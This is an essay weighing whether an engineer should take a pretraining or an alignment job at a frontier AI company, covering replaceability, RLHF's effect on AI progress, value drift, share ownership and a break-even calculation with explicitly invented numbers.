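People who trust a particular company can argue that its success makes the world safer, because it keeps less careful companies from setting the pace. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. According to Wiblin, he thinks Anthropic is managing to race to win while still prioritising safety. He also rejects the idea that every AI company would like to slow down but feels forced to race. If some would race regardless, Anthropic would achieve less by stopping. 80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky is married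 to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in the company. The engineer should therefore check his reasoning instead of relying on his judgement.

### One engineer among thousands

Expert 8 quantified the claim that one person makes little difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would have enlarged the field by 1/6,000. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, two years of the engineer's work would bring powerful AI forward by about three hours (730 days divided by 6,000).

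That is probably too low for a pretraining engineer, since most people who write NeurIPS papers don't work on frontier models. The same calculation gives about 18 hours if 1,000 people directly advance the frontier, which is within Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate, and nearly two and a half days if only 300 do.

Individuals also differ enormously in how much they speed up AI progress. Expert 9 argued that AI talent is so concentrated that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large amount of total progress. Christiano (2023) gave a rare estimate for a real person, himself, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people accelerating AI the most, but not among the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period,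 and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. He called these wild guesses, but a few tenths of a percent is more than ten times Expert 8's figure.

A typical new hire has much less effect than Christiano did, but the engineer's plan for the pretraining job works best if she isn't typical. She would gain the most credibility with her colleagues by making the next model much better, but that would also do the most harm. Expert 11 thought that someone who discovered how to build AGI six months sooner should probably keep the discovery from their employer. If the engineer did that, she would get no credit for the discovery.

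Expert 8 compared a tiny contribution to capabilities with a larger contribution to safety later. The same reasoning is also a reason to work on safety now, since far fewer people work on it and each additional person makes up a larger share of the field.

### Whether someone else would take the job

If the engineer turns down the pretraining job, the company will presumably offer it to someone else. The philosopher William MacAskill's *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference* (2014) used this kind of reasoning to defend taking a lucrative but morally controversial job in order to give to charity. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, warned readers not to rely too much on this reasoning. The article argues that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it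 appears, not that it is zero, and that people go wrong when they use it to ignore the harm a job does.

How much a company gains by hiring the engineer depends on how it hires. Suppose, for illustration, that she would produce 10% more than the runner-up. If the company has one vacancy and will certainly fill it, it gains only that extra 10% by hiring her. If it hires everyone who is good enough, it employs both of them and gains all of her work. Even with one vacancy, the runner-up might be working for a competitor a month later.

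80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as a sign that companies are short of talent. According to an EA Forum summary of a 2024 interview, Anthropic's Nick Joseph said that the bottlenecks in AI progress were people and time rather than data or compute. The shortage may have eased since then because AI agents now do much of the work. But if one engineer can direct many agents, hiring another engineer could accelerate progress more than it would have in 2024.

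Replaceability also reduces the good she would do in the alignment job, because the company could hire someone else for that too. But companies have a commercial reason to improve their models whoever applies, whereas Neel Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many useful safety measures would take a very long time, or never happen, if safety teams didn't push for them.

The replaceability argument is also hard to accept when a whole industry uses it. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, criticises MacAskill's reliance on it. Almost anyone who turned mortgages into securities could have said that somebody else would have taken the job. But the post cites a man who claimed more than three decades of experience on Wall Street and thought these people would have to give away more than they had ever earned to undo the harm they had caused.

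### Alignment work that speeds up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case of alignment research that made models more useful. Christiano began working on it at OpenAI in 2017, when most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. He saw it as a first step towards more ambitious methods, such as debate, which need the same basic techniques. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team that adapted RLHF to language models and built much of the infrastructure for it. Other staff later used RLHF in OpenAI's products.

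Christiano argued that this had done little to accelerate AI. Imitation learning, in which a model copies examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. Safety researchers were also a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up.

A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought RLHF was responsible for most of the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had drawn an extra $10 billion of investment into AI. Christiano thought that sounded enormous, but the critic explained that total investment, broadly defined, was $200–500 billion. Christiano then accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2–5%, which he thought might bring AGI one or two weeks closer. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic expected more harm, because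 much of the extra money would go directly towards AGI and because ChatGPT might have made the race between companies much worse.

Christiano and the critic also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from human feedback. Christiano gave more credit to its free and simple chat interface. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to be a much worse product because Microsoft had trained it by other methods. But the critic was relying on another person's guess about those methods.

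Elsewhere in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano also argued that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, would have developed the technique anyway or found something equally good. The critic replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have left the technique alone if someone had convinced him that it would make AI easier to sell. If safety researchers each assume that someone else will do the work anyway, together they may speed up AI in a way none of them would choose.

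Another commenter thought that Christiano's work had done no good if others would have developed the technique without him, and had done harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, can still matter, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from Conjecture, an AI company that worked on alignment, also criticised the claim that doing capabilities work hardly matters if others would soon have done it, and argued that the downsides are much greater than they may appear.

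Christiano's estimates range from a few days to a few weeks, and they concern one of the most influential alignment researchers and one of the most successful software products ever. Even if the true figures are several times higher, an ordinary member of an alignment team would accelerate AI much less. The engineer's alignment job would probably do some harm this way, but less than the pretraining job.

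She can reduce the harm further by applying Nanda's test and choosing projects that advance safety more than they advance capabilities in general. If she accepted only work with no effect on capabilities, she would probably have to give up most useful projects, though Nanda told 80,000 Hours that evaluations are an exception because they help in a different way.

### The objection to all safety work at these companies

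Some critics on AI safety forums think this way of counting leaves out most of the damage. They argue that safety staff mainly enable companies to keep building larger models, or give them an excuse to. A reassuring test result helps a company defend its next release, and a respected safety team helps it look responsible to legislators and recruits. The critics also expect managers to favour research that improves the product over work on controlling AI smarter than people.

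Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments shows how hard it is to judge the effect of safety work. The staff who checked those environments slowed capabilities work but also helped it resume, so a supporter could credit them with making the model safer and a critic could fault them for helping Anthropic continue.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to work on Claude's character, agrees with much of the criticism. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology these companies are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He doesn't think anyone, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He also writes that nobody in a wiser and better coordinated world would allow these companies to develop the technology yet.

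Carlsmith took the job anyway. He accepts that an employee will usually strengthen whatever the company is already doing, but thinks some people's work pushes hard enough in a better direction to outweigh this. He knows people working on safety at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic, and believes they are right to be there. He also thinks restraining AI development won't be enough, because somebody has to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. One commenter thought his post read like a complete justification for turning the job down.

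The objection seriously challenges the claim that the alignment job does more good than harm, but it doesn't support taking the pretraining job instead. An engineer who agreed with the critics would turn down both jobs and apply to a government institute or an independent evaluator.

### The trade-off between career capital and harm

The alignment jobs that would give the engineer most of the career capital she could gain in pretraining are often the ones that advance capabilities most. An implementation role would give her production skills and the respect of the people who train the model, partly because her work would improve the product. A research role on small models might contribute almost nothing to the product, but it would give her fewer production skills and less of that respect. A safety role would give her all the career capital of the pretraining job only if it involved helping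 to run pretraining.

Security work is a partial exception, because a security engineer learns how the company's production systems work without making the model more capable. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is. Evaluation is another exception. People who design dangerous-capability tests gain skills and credibility that governments value, although companies can also use the test results to guide training.

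Capabilities roles involve a similar trade-off. An engineer who keeps a data pipeline running does less to accelerate AI progress than one who finds a more efficient way to train models, but she also gains less of the research experience that was supposed to justify taking the job.

### Value drift

Career capital is useful to safety only if the engineer still wants to use it for safety. Expert 4 could easily imagine someone joining a company to learn machine learning, making friends with AI researchers, coming to admire the systems they build and ending up convinced that people exaggerate the risk. She might change her mind without hearing any argument that would have persuaded her before she joined. This is value drift, which differs from changing one's mind for good reasons.

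Expert 1 had noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to think, or come to think, that alignment will be fairly easy. Expert 1 attributed much of this to wishful thinking and a desire to fit in, but gave no figures. Optimists may also be more likely to apply to these companies. 80,000 Hours thinks a person's concern about risk is unlikely to reverse completely, because the leading companies are at least somewhat worried about risk too. It adds that colleagues can improve a person's beliefs with good arguments.

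People can drift without changing their opinions. Expert 1 warned that someone in a comfortable capabilities job might keep getting promoted and never get around to the most important safety work. An engineer might believe in the danger as firmly as ever and still find a reason each year to stay until the next model is finished.

Working on a safety team probably offers some protection against losing concern about AI risk. The engineer's colleagues would discuss the risks daily, and keeping up with safety research would be part of her job. In September 2026, several safety employees at Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that AI might kill everyone, so their work evidently hadn't convinced them that the danger was small. But safety teams hire people who are already worried, and employees who have lost interest are less likely to speak out. Capabilities work doesn't always make people less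 concerned, either. Jacob Coxon became more worried during years of pretraining work.

Safety staff may drift in ways that are harder to notice. An employer can gradually persuade them to work on whatever might conceivably help safety, instead of whatever would help it most. One forum user described a friend who had done alignment work at OpenAI and who, a few months after leaving, was appalled by problems the friend had previously dismissed. The story is second-hand, but it concerns someone whom being on a safety team is supposed to protect from this drift.

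Nanda finds it difficult to hold views very different from those of the people around him. He told 80,000 Hours that anyone who finds this at least as hard as he does probably shouldn't join a company with little interest in safety. Carlsmith had the advantage of publishing his main views on AI before he joined Anthropic, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company. He declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues' views, because his colleagues might be right.

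Expert 1 favoured spending some time inside frontier companies and some outside. Before she starts, the engineer could also write down what would make her leave, and ask a friend outside the industry to go through the list with her every year.

### Financial ties

Pay can keep people in the wrong job in both safety and capabilities roles. Pay packages often reward staying, at least in the first few years, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of this. Shares can also make it harder for former staff to criticise a company, but the incentive to stay can do harm long before an employee wants to speak out.

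Owning shares may distort a safety employee's work more directly than a capabilities employee's. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting shares, since he could lose a great deal of money if he concluded that further training or deployment was unsafe. A pretraining engineer with shares has the same reason to hope that the model is safe, but she is less likely to be responsible for determining whether it is.

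Carlsmith said he would try to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic and seeing its shares lose value. He admitted that this wouldn't completely remove the incentive. He also pointed out that someone who owns shares in other AI companies has a similar problem, though an employee has more opportunity to affect the value of the company's shares. The engineer could sell her shares when the rules allow, or commit in advance to giving some away, but she would still have to avoid getting used to the salary.

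### A break-even example

The engineer can compare the two jobs by estimating how much career capital the alignment job must give her to be the better choice. The inequality used earlier left out the chance that she won't go on to work on safety. She should include it, because her values may drift and safety jobs are hard to get.

Let B be the later good she could do with all the career capital of the pretraining job, provided she then works on safety. Let s be the retained share (called r earlier), so the alignment job's career capital is worth sB. The chance that she later works on safety is p, the direct good she does in the job is D, and the direct harm is H. The subscripts s and c stand for the safety role and the capabilities role. The safety role is the better choice if

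p_s·s·B + D_s − H_s > p_c·B + D_c − H_c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that B is 100, D_s is 10, D_c is 0, H_s is 2, H_c is 10 and p_s is 0.9. The left side is then 90s + 8. If p_c is also 0.9, the right side is 80, and the two sides are equal when s is 0.8. So she should take the alignment job if it gives her more than four-fifths of the career capital that the capabilities job would.

If the pretraining job reduces her chance of working on safety later to 0.6, the right side falls to 50 and the break-even share falls to about 0.47. The alignment job would then be better even if it gave her only half as much career capital. The table shows how the break-even share changes when one of the other assumptions changes. All the numbers are invented.

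| Assumption | Break-even s if p_c = 0.9 | Break-even s if p_c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| One capabilities engineer does little harm (H_c = 1) | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| One capabilities engineer does a lot of harm (H_c = 50) | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| Half as much later good (B = 50) | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| A fifth as much later good (B = 20) | 0 | Safety role is better at any s |

The engineer therefore has good reason to think hard about p_c. Nobody has measured it, but in this example a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 matters more than changing H_c from 10 to 1. She might also be wrong to assume that p_c is lower than p_s. A pretraining engineer who wants to move into an implementation role could be an attractive candidate, and an alignment researcher might become discouraged and leave the field.

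B depends on how long she has to use what she has learned. If she could do 10 units of good a year with full career capital, ten years of later work would make B equal to 100. If powerful AI arrives after five of those years, and nothing she does afterwards makes much difference, B falls to 50. If it arrives after two, B is only 20, and the direct effects of the first job matter more than the career capital. She would also have less time to switch teams, which would lower p_c.

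B might not fall in proportion to the time left, because the last years before powerful AI could be the most important. If a year of safety work then did five times as much good as a year now, two of those years could be worth as much as ten now. But someone still working on pretraining would miss those years, so this possibility is also a reason not to postpone safety work for long.

The same method can compare different alignment jobs. Suppose a research role has a retained share of 0.5 and does 1 unit of harm, while an implementation role has a retained share of 0.85 and does 6. With B, D_s and p_s as before, the research role scores 54 and the implementation role 80.5. If p_c is 0.9, the pretraining job scores 80, which is slightly below the implementation role and well above the research role.

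If acceleration is ten times as harmful in all three jobs, the order changes. The research role scores 45, the implementation role 26.5 and the pretraining job −10. Someone who thinks acceleration is that harmful should accept less career capital to work further from the product. People who disagree about taking implementation roles may therefore agree about what those roles teach and differ only on how dangerous it is to speed up AI.

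### Refusing the trade-off on principle

Some people would reject the calculation however carefully the engineer chose the numbers, because they think it is wrong to help build something that may kill people, even to learn how to prevent the deaths later. According to an abstract of *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (MacAskill, 2017), pursuing a career that directly does significant harm is a mistake in the vast majority of cases, even when its benefits seem greater. The 80,000 Hours analysis examines a case close to the engineer's, in which someone joins a political campaign she thinks might be harmful because the connections would let her do more good later.

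Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health law centre at Harvard, discussed people who take harmful jobs to fund charity and compared them with a bomber pilot who foresees civilian deaths but doesn't intend them. It doesn't seem right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others. So a person shouldn't take a job that does great harm if the benefit is only slightly greater.

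The calculation can include a moderate version of this view. If the engineer counts each unit of harm three times, H_c becomes 30 and H_s becomes 6, and the break-even share falls from 0.8 to about 0.62 when p_c is 0.9. The calculation can't include a stricter version, because its supporters believe no amount of later good could justify the harm.

80,000 Hours doesn't rule out such trade-offs, since almost every action carries some risk. A strict ban would also rule out much alignment research, because that research can speed up AI as a side effect. People who want to allow alignment work but not pretraining usually judge a job by its primary effect. That test separates the engineer's two offers clearly enough, but it is harder to apply to an implementation role whose results go straight into the next product.

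Others object mainly to the policy the engineer would be following, and less to the harm she does individually. Expert 3 argued that people who do capabilities work for good reasons weaken the message they could send by refusing together. Carlsmith also mentions decision theories on which a person should consider everyone who reasons as she does. One pretraining engineer might bring powerful AI forward by only a few hours, but a thousand people who took such jobs to prepare for later safety work could bring it forward by much more.

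MacAskill's earlier paper also considered an objection based on integrity. An engineer who believes that her company is endangering everyone may find it intolerable to make its models more capable, whatever she plans to do afterwards. If the work doesn't trouble her, she may have reason to wonder whether her beliefs have changed since she accepted the job.
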